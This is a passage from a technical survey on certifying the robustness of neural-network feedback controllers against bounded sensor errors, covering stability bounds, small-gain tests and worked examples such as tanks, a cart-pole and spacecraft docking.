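A certified average of 190 out of 200 implies that at least 90% of runs last more than 100 steps, because otherwise the average would be below 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 100 = 190. It does not imply that any run finishes, since every run could end at step 190.

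A more direct approach is to apply the policy-smoothing formula to the safety limit itself. Kumar and colleagues prove the formula for any yes-or-no outcome, so one can choose "the level stays below the rim for the first 1,000 steps" and ignore the reward. This gives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe under any sensor error within the budget.

The number of test runs limits the strength of this statement. After 10,000 runs without an overflow, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is at least 0.9997. The guaranteed probability is then 0.992 for B = σ, 0.92 for B = 2σ, and less than one half for any budget above 3.4σ.

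Those test runs also determine which load disturbances the result covers. The formula accounts for the worst sensor error within the budget, but it accounts for rain only through p. If it rained lightly during the tests, the certified probability does not apply to a storm.

A smoothed tank also cannot have a limit that holds for all time. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so a sequence of large noise values will eventually push the level over any rim, even when the gauge is exact.

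## What must be added to turn an action bound into a trajectory bound

A per-step certificate bounds how much a wrong reading can change the action at a given state. Bounding the trajectory also requires constraining how the policy reacts once the plant has moved to a different state. Several assumptions make a trajectory bound possible, and they differ in how much knowledge of the plant they require and how large the resulting bound is.

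### Discrete actions that never change

Suppose a plant is deterministic, its actions are discrete, and certificates show that no allowed reading changes the action at any state a clean run visits. The disturbed run starts at the same state as the clean one. Whenever the two runs are at the same state, they take the same action and so move to the same next state. By induction, the two runs are identical. Wu and colleagues use this argument as the starting point of their branching search over possible runs.

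For example, suppose a pump raises a tank's level by 1 cm per step when it is on, and a drain lowers it by 1 cm per step when the pump is off. The policy turns the pump on when the reading is below zero. From a start at 0.5 cm, the level alternates between 0.5 and −0.5 cm. Reading errors smaller than 0.5 cm never change an action, so with ε = 0.4 cm the trajectory is the same as it would be without errors.

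In the clean run from 0.1 cm, the level alternates between 0.1 and −0.9 cm. If the first reading is −0.3 cm, the pump turns on and the level rises to 1.1 cm, which the clean run never reaches. One uncertified step is enough to invalidate the argument. Rain can also invalidate it, even from the certified start. If 0.2 cm falls once while the pump is on, the level then alternates between 0.7 and −0.3 cm, and at −0.3 cm an error of 0.4 cm changes the action. The guarantee therefore covers only sensor error, from starts that someone has checked.

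Neither event harms the tank. With ε = 0.4 cm and no further rain, its level stays between −1.4 and 1.4 cm, but proving this requires the tank's equation.

Certifying every step also takes many separate proofs. For a Q-network that averages its scores over noisy readings, Wu and colleagues certify the radius

(σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where σ is the size of the noise, and p₁ and p₂ are the average scores of the best action and the runner-up, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With σ = 1, p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.6, the radius is 0.29. Adding noise raises σ but brings the two averages closer together, so too much noise shrinks the radius. The averages come from random samples, and each radius therefore has some chance of being wrong. If that chance is 0.1% per step, the chances can add up to 100% over 1,000 steps. For 95% confidence in the whole run, it must be at most 0.005% per step.

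*CAMP in the Odyssey* gives a version with a separate error limit for each step, which suits a sensor whose accuracy varies by state. With continuous actions, the premise almost never holds, because nearly any error changes the action a little.

### A finite number of steps

For continuous actions, we need a bound on how fast the disturbed and clean runs can diverge. Let δ(t) be the distance between their states at time t, and let L be the policy's Lipschitz constant. Let a be the plant's sensitivity to its state, meaning that moving the state by some distance moves the next state by at most a times that distance, and let b be its sensitivity to the action.

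At step t, the wrong reading changes the action by at most U, and the policy's reaction to the plant having moved changes it by at most Lδ(t). Therefore

δ(t+1) ≤ aδ(t) + b(U + Lδ(t)) = Λδ(t) + bU, with Λ = a + bL.

Both runs start at the same state, so δ(0) = 0, and applying the inequality repeatedly gives

δ(t) ≤ bU(1 + Λ + … + Λᵗ⁻¹) = bU(Λᵗ − 1)/(Λ − 1).

With Λ = 1.1, b = 1 and U = 0.01, the bound is 0.16 after 10 steps and about 1,378 after 100. Tu and colleagues describe bounds of this kind as a discrete version of Grönwall's inequality. The bound does not require stability, and adding w̄ to bU extends it to cover a load disturbance of at most w̄ per step.

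The bound grows exponentially, so it is useful only for short tasks. In this example it stays below 1 for 25 steps, and halving U extends that to 31 steps.

In the draining tank, x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t), the policies u = 0.2y and u = −0.2y both have L = 0.2, which gives Λ = 1.1, and with ε = 0.05 cm both have U = 0.01 cm. Under u = 0.2y, a constant sensor error of 0.05 cm produces exactly the bound, about 14 metres after 100 steps in a tall enough tank. Under u = −0.2y, the level never moves by more than 0.033 cm. The bound grows so fast because it uses only a, b, L and U, so it has to cover both policies.

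If Λ < 1, the bound holds for all time and never exceeds bU/(1 − Λ). For the draining tank, Λ = 0.9 + L, so Λ < 1 exactly when 10L < 1, which is the small-gain condition.

### An incrementally stable nominal loop

The finite-horizon bound treats every reaction of the policy as harmful. One can avoid this by leaving the reaction inside the loop. Let x′ be the disturbed state, and write the disturbed action as

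π(x′ + d) = π(x′) + e, where e = π(x′ + d) − π(x′).

A plant with a faulty sensor therefore behaves exactly like the same plant with an exact sensor and an extra action e. The certificate bounds e by U at every state it covers. Now suppose that the nominal loop has the exponential form of incremental input-to-state stability, with constants C and ρ. Adding up the fading effects of all the extra actions gives

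|x′(t+1) − x(t+1)| ≤ CU(1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = CU/(1 − ρ).

Simchowitz and colleagues assume the same kind of exponential stability in their study of learning errors.

For the unstable plant x(t+1) = 1.05x(t) + u(t), the policy u = −0.06y gives a loop factor of ρ = 0.99, with C = 1 and U = 0.06ε. The bound is 0.06ε/0.01 = 6ε, which is the true worst case. For u = −0.55y, the formula gives 1.1ε, so it ranks the two policies correctly, unlike their action certificates.

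In loops that settle more slowly than exponentially, the distance is still at most γ(U), but γ can be very steep near zero. Tu and colleagues analyse a family of loops that includes

x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.5x(t)³/(1 + x(t)²) + 0.5e(t).

The pull towards zero is very weak near zero, so a constant e of 0.001 holds the state at about 0.1, and a constant e of 0.000001 holds it at 0.01. A thousandfold smaller certificate therefore reduces the deviation only tenfold.

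### The circularity over reachable states

The bound CU/(1 − ρ) requires a certificate at every state the disturbed plant reaches, but those states depend on how far the errors can move the plant, which is what the bound is supposed to establish. This circularity does not arise if U = Lε holds everywhere. Most certificates cover only a region, however, and then one has to show that the plant stays in it.

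Let U(R) be the largest certified action change at any state within a distance R of the clean run. The argument works if one can find an R for which

CU(R)/(1 − ρ) ≤ R.

The disturbed run then stays within a tube of radius R around the clean run, by the same step-by-step argument that Pfrommer and colleagues use to show that a learner stays close to its expert's path.

A suitable R does not always exist. Take the plant x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + x(t)³ + u(t) with the policy π(y) = −y³. With an exact sensor, the cubic terms cancel and the loop is 0.9x, so C/(1 − ρ) = 10. With the clean plant at its target,

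U(R) = 3R²ε + 3Rε² + ε³.

For ε = 0.1, one can search for R by starting at zero and repeatedly replacing the current guess R with 10U(R). The next four guesses are 0.01, 0.0133, 0.0145 and 0.0150. They converge just below 0.0153, so the state stays within 0.0153 of the target.

For ε = 0.2, the same search gives 0.08, 0.21, 0.61 and ever larger values, and no R satisfies the condition. For ε = 0.5, a constant error of −0.5 sends the state from the target to infinity. Someone who computed the certificate only at the target would have found U(0) = 0.125 and wrongly concluded that the state stays within 1.25.

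Wang and colleagues automate a search of this kind. Their algorithm starts with a trial range for the readings, uses a network verifier to find what actions can follow, and calculates what readings those actions can lead to. If the new range fits inside the trial range, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the algorithm slightly enlarges the new range and uses it as the next trial range. It stops without a proof if a state, reading or action violates its limit, or after 200 rounds.

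If a certificate covers only the states of a clean run, the policy's Lipschitz constant L can extend it to a tube of radius R around that run. Moving the state by up to R can shift the action for the exact reading and the action for the wrong reading by up to LR each. The change in action anywhere in the tube is therefore at most U₀ + 2LR, where U₀ is the largest certified change on the clean run. The trajectory stays in the tube if G(U₀ + 2LR) ≤ R, where G = C/(1 − ρ). If 2GL < 1, the smallest such R is GU₀/(1 − 2GL). With G = 10, L = 0.02, U₀ = 0.001 and ε = 1, this is about 0.017, whereas the bound from Lε alone is GLε = 0.2.

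One can also avoid the circularity by finding an invariant set first and doing the rest of the calculation inside it. Sangeerth, Ghosh and Jagtap (2026) do this in *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets*. They change coordinates so that the edge of the safe set moves to infinity, and prove that the state stays bounded in the new coordinates, which keeps it inside the safe set. They then prove that any two runs in the invariant set satisfy an incremental bound. The disturbance in their bound is a command added inside the controller, so an action error would first have to be converted into the units of that command.

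### Exponential stability and Lipschitz dynamics

Incremental stability can be hard to check. Two more familiar premises are that the nominal loop converges exponentially to its target from every starting state, and that any change in the state or action changes the next state by at most a constant multiple of its size. Together they bound the distance from the target. If the clean run stays at the target, this is also the trajectory bound.

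Write the nominal loop as x(t+1) = F(x(t)), and suppose that

- |x(t)| ≤ Cρᵗ|x(0)| from every start,
- F has Lipschitz constant m, and
- an action error e moves the next state by at most b|e|.

The proof builds a Lyapunov function, a measure of the state that shrinks at every undisturbed step. Choose a number r between ρ and 1, and a number of steps N large enough that C(ρ/r)ᴺ ≤ 1. Let V(x) be the largest of the N numbers

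|x|, |F(x)|/r, |F(F(x))|/r², …, |Fᴺ⁻¹(x)|/rᴺ⁻¹,

where Fᵏ means k steps of the nominal loop. V(x) is at least |x|, and an undisturbed step multiplies V by at most r. To see this, note that the list for F(x) is the list for x moved along by one place and multiplied by r. The one new entry is r|Fᴺ(x)|/rᴺ, which is at most r|x| by the choice of N.

V also has a finite Lipschitz constant K, because each entry has one. If m is larger than r, one can take K = (m/r)ᴺ⁻¹. An action error of at most U therefore adds at most KbU to V, so

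V(x(t+1)) ≤ rV(x(t)) + KbU,

and in the long run |x| is at most KbU/(1 − r).

This bound can be very large. With C = 2, ρ = 0.9, r = 0.95 and N = 13, it is 116bU for m = 1.1 and about 4,800bU for m = 1.5. A loop with the exponential incremental property and the same C and ρ has a bound of 20U.

Both premises are necessary, as the loop with the weakening pull and Teel and Hespanha's example showed, since each satisfies only one of them.

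Comparing two runs that are both away from the target requires every pair of undisturbed runs to converge exponentially to each other. The same construction then works with the distance between the runs in place of |x|. Tu and colleagues give an explicit gain for contracting loops. In the simplest case, which uses ordinary distance, the gain is b/(1 − √q), where each undisturbed step multiplies the squared distance by at most q. The loop factor of 0.99 gives q = 0.9801 and a gain of 100. Multiplying this gain by 0.06ε gives 6ε again.

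### Splitting off a linear part

The small-gain theorem is easier to apply than either kind of stability premise, but it cannot certify many stable loops. With u = −0.5y on the draining tank, the product of the gains is 10 × 0.5 = 5, which exceeds the theorem's limit of 1, even though the loop shrinks any offset to 0.4 of its size at each step.

The remedy is to move a linear part of the policy into the plant. Write

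π(y) = K₀y + r(y),

where K₀ is a fixed number, or a matrix if there are several readings, and r(y) is the remainder. The tank then obeys

x(t+1) = (0.9 + K₀)x(t) + K₀d(t) + r(y(t)),

and the test applies to a plant with the factor 0.9 + K₀ and a policy r. With K₀ = −0.5 the remainder is zero, the product of the gains is zero, and the bound is 0.5ε/0.6 = 0.83ε, which is exact.

A trained network may be close to a straight line, though not exactly one. If |r(y)| is never more than 0.1|y|, the regrouped plant has a gain of 1/0.6 = 1.67, the product of the two gains is 0.17, and the level stays within 1.2ε of the target. The test passes whenever |r(y)| ≤ c|y| for some constant c < 0.6.

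The choice of K₀ affects both which policies pass and how tight the bound is. With K₀ = −0.9, the regrouped plant has a gain of 1, and the test accepts any policy whose ratio of action to reading stays between −1.9 and 0.1, with some margin at each end. A linear policy stabilises this tank exactly when its slope is strictly between those limits, so the test no longer rejects any stabilising linear policy. But for u = −0.5y the bound rises to 2.2ε, because the test treats the remaining 0.4y as harmful.

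Unstable plants need this step because their own gain is infinite. Wang and colleagues suggest using either the slope of the policy at the target or the average of a verifier's upper and lower linear bounds on the network's output as K₀. K₀ must stabilise the plant by itself. When the sensors do not measure the whole state, finding such a K₀ can be NP-hard.

Wang and colleagues also replace the ratio |r(y)|/|y| with a range. They use the verifier to find the largest remainder over all readings up to a given size, then check that remainders and sensor errors of that size cannot produce a larger reading. This test passes whenever the gain test does, and sometimes when the gain test fails. It also applies to discontinuous policies.

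Suppose the tank's valve rounds −0.5y to the nearest multiple of 0.2 cm. This policy has no finite Lipschitz constant, but the remainder is never more than 0.1 cm. With a sensor error of at most 1 cm, the level stays within (0.5 + 0.1)/0.6 = 1 cm of the target. If the remainder is instead bounded in proportion to the reading, the bound must be at least 0.5|y|, because a reading of 0.2 cm can produce an action of 0.2 cm instead of 0.1 cm. The gain test then guarantees only that the level stays within 10 cm of the target.

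Researchers apply the same idea inside the network. *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2020) recentres every neuron before testing stability. For a neuron whose output lies between the lines of slope 0 and 1, this means subtracting the line of slope 0.5 and rescaling the remainder to lie between the lines of slope −1 and 1. Earlier work fixed the lower slope at zero, which the paper describes as too coarse for loops with a network controller. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) calls this loop transformation a standard technique in control. *Imitation Learning with Safety and L2 Stability Certificates for Boundary Control* (2025) uses the transformation to redesign the controller and its stability proof together.

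Small-gain proofs for real machines usually need further assumptions. *Neural-ESO* (Zhang, Suganda and colleagues, 2026) uses a network to predict the force that disturbs a quadrotor close to the ground, and a conventional observer to correct the prediction. The gains that couple tracking errors and observer errors grow in proportion to the network's Lipschitz constant. The proof that both errors eventually stay within a fixed limit also assumes bounds on the reference path and on how fast the true disturbance and the control signal change. *Neural-ESO* enforces the last of these bounds by capping how much the control signal changes from one sample to the next.

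### The action change as a free disturbance

The bound CU/(1 − ρ) holds for any sequence of action errors e between −U and U. That includes every sequence a faulty sensor can cause, so the bound is safe. But the real error depends on the state and the sensor error, so the bound also covers sequences that no sensor error could cause, which makes it pessimistic.

With the cubic policy, for example, an error d in the reading changes the action by −3x²d − 3xd² − d³, and the middle term always pushes the state towards the target. The search for R treats that term as harmful and finds no bound for ε = 0.2, even though a state that starts at the target stays within 0.041 of it under every allowed error.

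Treating the whole action as free, and not just the certified change, is far more pessimistic. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, illustrate this with the plant

ẋ₁ = −2x₁ + x₂,
ẋ₂ = x₁ − 2x₂ + u,

and the policy u = −3x₁ − 3x₂. The plant is stable without control, and the policy is meant to bring it back faster. They look for a rectangle, with |x₁| ≤ ξ₁ and |x₂| ≤ ξ₂, that the state never leaves.

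If u can be any action the policy takes somewhere in the rectangle, no rectangle passes. At the point (0, ξ₂) on the upper edge, the method has to allow u = 3ξ₂, which pushes the state out, even though the policy takes that action only at the opposite point, (0, −ξ₂). Jafarpour and colleagues write that this approach "essentially treats neural networks controllers as adversaries".

If we allow only the actions that the policy takes on the edge being checked, rectangles pass when ξ₁ is between 0.5 and 1.25 times ξ₂. Substituting the policy's formula into the plant, so that each state has its own action, raises the upper limit to 2.5 times ξ₂. Similarly, for sensor errors, we can keep π(x′) in the loop and let only e vary freely.

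### Errors in the plant model

The argument for unchanged discrete actions needs no equation for the plant if the clean run comes from the real plant. If it comes from a simulator, the real plant will visit slightly different states, and the certificates must also cover those states. All the other premises need numbers that describe the plant.

The finite-horizon bound requires the sensitivities a and b, and small errors in them compound with each step. Increasing Λ from 1.1 to 1.11 raises the 100-step bound from about 1,378 to about 3,100.

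How a model error affects the stability premises depends on how quickly the loop settles. Suppose the model of the drifting plant is x(t+1) = 1.05x(t) + u(t), but the true coefficient is slightly higher. The table gives the largest long-run deviation that sensor errors of at most ε can cause.

| True coefficient | Policy u = −0.06y | Policy u = −0.55y |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 6ε | 1.10ε |
| 1.055 | 12ε | 1.11ε |
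| 1.06 | no limit | 1.12ε |

A 1% error in one coefficient removes the bound for the policy with the smaller action certificate and barely affects the other.

Such an error grows with the state, so one cannot treat it as another bounded disturbance. A coefficient that is wrong by 0.01 adds 0.01x at every step. This forms another feedback loop around the plant, and the proof must include that loop's gain. For the draining tank with K₀ = −0.5 and |r(y)| ≤ 0.1|y|, an uncertainty of 0.05 in the coefficient 0.9 raises the bound from 1.2ε to 1.33ε.

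Wang and colleagues put all such errors into a separate block whose output is at most a known multiple of its input. To estimate that multiple, they run the plant with random actions for episodes of 30 steps and fit a linear model. They refit the model to 100 resampled versions of the data and take the largest deviation of each coefficient. The estimate shrinks as they add episodes and holds with high probability in their tests, but it is not a proven bound.

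*Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) covers more kinds of model error, including time delays, saturation and dynamics the model leaves out. It replaces each unknown component with an inequality relating its inputs and outputs, and proves stability for all components that satisfy their inequalities. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) starts from the controller and uses bisection to find the largest disk margin it can certify. A disk margin is a standard measure of how much the strength and timing of a loop's signals can change together before the loop becomes unstable.

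With a learned model, the guarantee may hold only with some probability. Sangeerth and colleagues learn the unknown part of the plant from 1,500 noisy measurements. In their simulated oscillator, the incremental bound has a gain of 1.8 from command to state, compared with 0.5 for the same setting with a perfect model. An earlier design added a constant to the incremental bound to cover the model error, so the bound did not guarantee that two runs with identical inputs would converge. The new proof avoids the constant by also bounding how quickly the model error changes with the state, so the error affects two runs almost equally as they approach each other.

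The guarantee holds with probability at least 0.998, given a known limit on how complicated the unknown part of the plant can be. In the examples, that limit is estimated from the simulation itself. The probability is over the noise in the training data, not over individual runs, so if the data happen to be misleading, the guarantee may fail for as long as the controller is in use.

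## Closed-loop certificates computed for neural-network controllers

Researchers have carried out proofs of this kind for particular networks and simulated plants. In 2019, Wang and colleagues combined a model of the plant with the bounds that verifiers compute for one evaluation of a network. To their knowledge, they were the first to do this for a closed loop under a persistent worst-case perturbation.

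### A cart-pole with a faulty angle sensor

The method looks for limits on four signals: ȳ on the reading, ū on the action, and ᾱ and δ̄ on the signals that enter and leave a block representing errors in the plant model. According to Theorem 1 of the paper, the signals stay within these limits for all time if three conditions hold:

1. For every reading of size at most ȳ, the network returns an action of size at most ū.
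2. As long as the signal entering the model-error block has never exceeded ᾱ, the signal leaving it does not exceed δ̄.
3. Even if the sensor errors, actions and model errors all have their largest allowed sizes and most harmful signs, the reading does not exceed ȳ and the signal entering the block does not exceed ᾱ.

A network verifier checks condition 1. Condition 3 depends only on the plant model and can be checked by adding up the absolute values of the plant's responses, as in the calculation of the heater's peak gain.

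The proof is by induction over time steps. The plant starts at rest on its target, so the first reading contains only sensor error, which condition 3 keeps within ȳ. Condition 1 then limits the first action, and condition 2 limits the first model error. Each later reading depends on the sensor errors and on earlier actions and model errors, all within their limits, so condition 3 keeps that reading within ȳ too. The argument would be circular if a reading could depend on the action computed from it, so the theorem excludes such plants.

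Suppose the draining tank, x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t), has the policy u = 0.2y, which reacts in the wrong direction. The valve can change the level by at most 0.05 cm per step, and the sensor error is at most 1 cm. The small-gain test fails because the product of the gains is 10 × 0.2 = 2. The search for ȳ starts at zero, where the policy takes no action, but sensor error alone can produce readings of up to 1 cm. Those readings cause actions of up to 0.05 cm, which over time can move the level by 0.5 cm, so readings can reach 1.5 cm. Readings of up to 1.5 cm still cause actions of at most 0.05 cm, so the limits are consistent and the level stays within 0.5 cm of the target.

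This does not prove that the level returns to the target. Even with an exact sensor, any small offset in this tank grows until it approaches 0.5 cm. Wang and colleagues accept this limitation because, even in a stable loop, a persistent error keeps the state away from its target.

Their test case was a cart-pole, a cart that moves back and forth to keep a pole upright. The policy was a small ReLU network with 16 neurons per hidden layer. They changed the usual reward to get a steadier policy, because many policies with a perfect training reward became unstable in longer runs. An upright pole is unstable, so they first moved a linear part of the policy into the plant. They then perturbed only the reading of the pole's angle and calculated how far the pole itself could tilt.

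A small-gain test using the network's Lipschitz constant gave a bound only for sensor errors up to 0.014 degrees, however much tilt the user would accept. The reported angles use this limit as their unit. If the pole may tilt by up to 50 units (0.7 degrees), the new test certifies sensor errors of up to 5.3 units (about 0.074 degrees).

Wang and colleagues also compared random sensor errors with an adversarial sequence, both limited to 5 units. In a million random steps, more than five hours of simulated time, the pole never tilted by more than 5.2 units. The adversarial sequence lasted 50 seconds and tilted it by 31.4 units, because its timing matched the loop's resonance. The certificate guarantees a tilt of at most 50 units for errors of this size, so the true maximum in their model lies between 31.4 and 50. For errors below one unit, the certified bound is nearly exact, because the adversarial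 sequence almost reaches it.

These figures come from a linearised model, which treats the pole's motion as exactly proportional to its angle, speed and the force on the cart. The approximation is very good at tilts below one degree, but the proof does not cover the remaining error. Using a model fitted to 100 episodes from the nonlinear simulation, and the unproved error estimate described in the previous section, the researchers could certify almost as much as with the true linearised model.

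The comparison with the small-gain test also relies on a Lipschitz constant that Wang and colleagues estimated by sampling, which can miss the steepest part of the network. The true constant may be larger, in which case a valid small-gain test would certify less than 0.014 degrees and the factor of 5.3 would understate the advantage of the new test.

### Docking a spacecraft

Bounding actions by a range leaves out how the neurons act together. A more detailed method uses an inequality for each neuron, stating that its output changes by between 0 and 1 times the change in its input. It combines these inequalities with the plant's equations in one matrix condition, which a semidefinite programming solver tries to satisfy. The matrix has at least one row per neuron, so the method runs out of memory on large networks. A small-gain test needs much less memory but reduces the whole network to one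 Lipschitz constant.

Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, developed a method between these two. It uses a fast Lipschitz-estimation routine to summarise the earlier layers and keeps the last layers and the plant in a smaller matrix condition. It then adjusts the terms linking the network and plant, for up to ten rounds in the experiments. If it finds no certificate, it returns "unknown", since one may still exist.

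The bound is on an energy gain for the difference between two runs. In the main example, a 12 kg spacecraft approaches another in orbit, and the disturbance is an error in the thrust. Each thruster's strength may also differ from its nominal value by up to 5%. The full method bounds the gain at 1.15, the new method at 1.23, and the best small-gain test at 1.79.

A thrust error of 0.01 newtons that lasts an hour, or 3,600 one-second steps, has an ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of 0.6. With a gain of 1.23, the difference between the disturbed and undisturbed runs has a norm of at most 0.74, with metres and metres per second combined. This limits the root-mean-square difference to about 0.012, but the limit at any single step is 0.74, which is much looser, as with any energy gain.

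None of these figures covers sensor error, because the linear controller and the network both receive the true state. The general model includes a term for disturbances at the network's input, but the docking example sets it to zero. The main controller is a standard linear one, and the network, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, only adds a bounded correction. The result therefore provides little evidence about networks that have to stabilise a plant by themselves.

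Wang, Seiler and colleagues tested how the method scales using artificial plants and networks with 50 neurons per layer. The table gives the best gain bound from each approach for a plant with one state.

| Layers | Full method | Small-gain test | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.48 | 7.40 | 6.51 |
| 60 | 6.41 | 7.14 | 6.46 |
| 100 | out of memory | 7.35 | 6.49 |
| 5,000 | out of memory | 7.61 | 6.92 |

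On a laptop with 16 GB of memory, the full method failed for networks of 80 or more layers. At 100 layers its matrix would have about 5,000 rows, while the largest matrix condition in the new method has about 100. For a plant with five states and a network of 5,000 layers, the new method gave a bound of 7.72 and the small-gain method gave 10.29. Networks that control real plants usually have only a few layers, so the new method's smaller loss of accuracy matters more for them than the 5,000-layer result.

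### Networks that replace a predictive controller

Model predictive control uses a model to plan several steps ahead, applies the first action, and then plans again from the new state. The planning can be too slow for a small on-board computer, so researchers train networks to imitate it. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, treat the network's imitation error as a bounded error in the action. They design the predictive controller to tolerate action errors up to a chosen size, and then train a network whose error stays below that size.

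The main example is a simulated chemical reactor with four concentrations as its state. The controller sets the concentration of one ingredient in the feed, between 1.0 and 1.5 moles per litre, and must tolerate action errors of up to 0.05. An error of that size moves the next state by at most 0.0025. Other disturbances may add 0.001, and each step can multiply an existing deviation by up to 1.11. Nine steps ahead, the total deviation can reach about 0.05, so the plan must stay that far from the concentration limits.

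This is the finite-horizon bound of the previous section, but it only has to cover the ten steps of one plan because the controller replans from the actual state at each step. A condition on the end of each plan ensures that another plan will exist.

The remaining task is to show that the network's error never exceeds 0.05. At the training points, the error may be at most 0.01. Between them, it can grow no faster than the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the network and the predictive controller, which are 3.5 and about 3.15. Every state must therefore lie within

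(0.05 − 0.01)/(3.5 + 3.15) ≈ 0.006

of a training point. Covering the region this densely took 6,417,883 points. In 16,000 later evaluations, the largest error was about 0.0009, far below the permitted 0.05.

For this argument, Alsmeier and colleagues estimated the predictive controller's Lipschitz constant from its slopes at 10,000 points and used a grid to approximate the region where it always finds a plan. The steepest slope or a gap in the region could lie between the points they checked. The theorem also requires a suitable training point on the same smooth piece of the control rule, which a dense grid alone does not guarantee.

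The theorem guarantees input-to-state stability "almost surely", meaning with probability one, because the predictive controller's rule can have kinks or jumps at exceptional states, where the argument about slopes fails. The proof assumes random disturbances with a continuous distribution, so the probability of landing exactly on such a state is zero. This assumption doesn't cover an attacker, who could choose disturbances to aim for one of these states.

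In the equations, the network receives the true state, but the same argument could cover a small sensor error. With L = 3.5, an error of at most 0.001 moles per litre changes the network's action by at most 0.0035. Subtracting this from the 0.05 allowance would leave 0.0465 for imitation error, so the training grid would need about 44% more points. This would turn a per-step action certificate into a closed-loop guarantee, because the predictive controller's design accounts for what the plant does after each wrong action.

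Xie and colleagues include sensor error from the start. Their network with memory controls a different simulated reactor and receives only a noisy concentration reading, with no temperature measurement. The target concentration is 3.5 kilomoles per cubic metre, and the noise never exceeds 0.04.

A Lyapunov function was learned together with the policy. It may rise at a single step as long as a weighted combination over two steps falls, apart from a term that depends on the noise. This condition and the state limits were then checked in 150,000 simulated runs, with no violations. If the probability of violating a condition were above 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no violation in 150,000 runs would be less than one in a million. The test therefore gives 99.9999% confidence that the probability of a violation is at most 1 in 10,000 for each condition.

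That probability applies to one run of 80 half-hour steps from a start-up state, so it is not a probability of failure per year. It also depends on the real reactor behaving like the simulated one and having the same noise distribution.

### Unknown plants and changing controllers

All the methods so far start from a model, sometimes one fitted to data. *Data-driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, by Zhang, Coulson and Xu, instead proves stability directly from recorded states and actions. The plant is linear with unknown coefficients, and the network's weights are known.

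For a tank x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) with unknown a and b, two exact recordings can be enough. Suppose an action of −0.5 cm took the level from 1 cm to 0.4 cm, and an action of −0.3 cm took it from 0.4 cm to 0.06 cm. Only a = 0.9 and b = 1 fit both. But if the policy had always been u = −0.5y, the recordings would determine only a − 0.5b, and a new policy could still destabilise the tank. The theorem therefore requires recordings in which states and actions vary independently enough, and the paper notes that data from a running controller may not meet it.

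When the recordings contain noise, many plants fit them. The method then searches for a single certificate that works for every plant consistent with the data, given a limit on the total noise. If it finds one, the state of any plant that satisfies the assumptions is guaranteed to return to the target from anywhere in an ellipsoid around it, provided that nothing disturbs the loop afterwards. A stable nominal loop of this kind tolerates some small sensor error, but the certificate gives no bound on that error.

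A different problem arises when the policy changes during operation, as in the hotel controller that retrains every night. Switching between two policies can destabilise a plant even if each policy would stabilise it alone. Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, allow a switch only if

(plant gain) × (new controller's gain + 1) × (distance from target) ≤ r,

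where r is a budget for that switch. With a plant gain of 10, a controller gain of 0.5 and a budget of 3, the state must be within 0.2 of the target.

This method needs a model of the plant, which must be stable or already have a stabilising controller. The controller calculates the latest disturbance by comparing the state the model predicted with the actual state. If signals are measured by energy, the squares of all the budgets must have a finite sum and the disturbance must die out. If a disturbance such as rain never stops, the state might not come close enough to the target for another switch.

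The table compares what each result covers.

| Work | Disturbance | Region | Knowledge of the plant | Strength of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, cart-pole | Any bounded error in the angle sensor | States reachable from rest at the target | Linearised model | Certain for that model |
| Wang and colleagues, docking | Any thrust disturbance, measured by energy | All states | Linear model, thruster strength within 5% | Certain for that model |
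| Alsmeier and colleagues | Bounded random disturbance of the state | Estimated invariant set | Nonlinear model with estimated constants | Probability one, if the estimates hold |
| Xie and colleagues | Bounded random sensor noise | Starts produced by the start-up procedure | Nonlinear simulator | At most 1 violation in 10,000 runs, with 99.9999% confidence |
| Zhang and colleagues | None after the recordings end | Ellipsoid around the target | Recorded data from a linear plant | Certain if the noise in the data is within its limit |
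| Saccani and colleagues | Disturbance of the state, with finite energy | All states | Model and a bound on its gain | Certain for that model |

Only the cart-pole result covers a sensor error that an adversary can choose anew at every step, for an unlimited number of steps. It also has the simplest requirement, a limit on one angle.

### What the computations cost

Computing the exact range of a network's actions is NP-complete, so Wang, Weng and Daniel used a faster verifier that gives an outer bound. Each round of their search calls the verifier, and they repeated the search with different sizes of sensor error to find the largest error they could certify.

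Methods that use an inequality for each neuron need much more computation as the network grows. This is also true of the data-based method of Zhang, Coulson and Xu, but using data instead of a model does not make its matrix condition larger than the corresponding condition for a known plant.

The number of points in a training grid depends mainly on the number of states. Halving the distance between points in the four-state reactor takes 16 times as many points, and adding a fifth state, another concentration with the same range, would take roughly 100 times as many. The predictive controller must compute the correct action at every point. Alsmeier and colleagues measured an average of 20.7 milliseconds per action on a laptop, so 6.4 million points would take about 37 hours on one processor thread. This computation happens before the network is in use, and the finished network needs only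 0.59 milliseconds per action.

With simulation, the number of runs needed does not grow with the number of states. The 150,000 runs would support the same probability statement for a reactor with 50 states, although each run would take longer. The number of runs depends instead on how low the limit on the probability of a violation must be. Lowering that limit to one violation in 100,000 runs, at the same confidence, would take about ten times as many runs, and no number of runs would reduce it to zero.

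### Smooth policies under attack

Barbara and colleagues provide the best evidence for judging policies by their Lipschitz bounds, without any closed-loop calculation. On the pendulum, constraining the bound to 4 lowered the score without an attack only slightly, from −153 to −157. Smoother policies did better under attack and also with sensor delays. They repeated the training ten times with different initial weights.

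Pong showed the same pattern under random noise and two kinds of attack. The unconstrained network lost when the image was changed by amounts almost too small to see. Under random noise, a policy with a bound of 10 lost only when the noise was strong enough to make the game hard for a person. As on the pendulum, the trend reversed when the bound was too small. This happened at a bound of 5 in Pong, although those policies may not have finished training.

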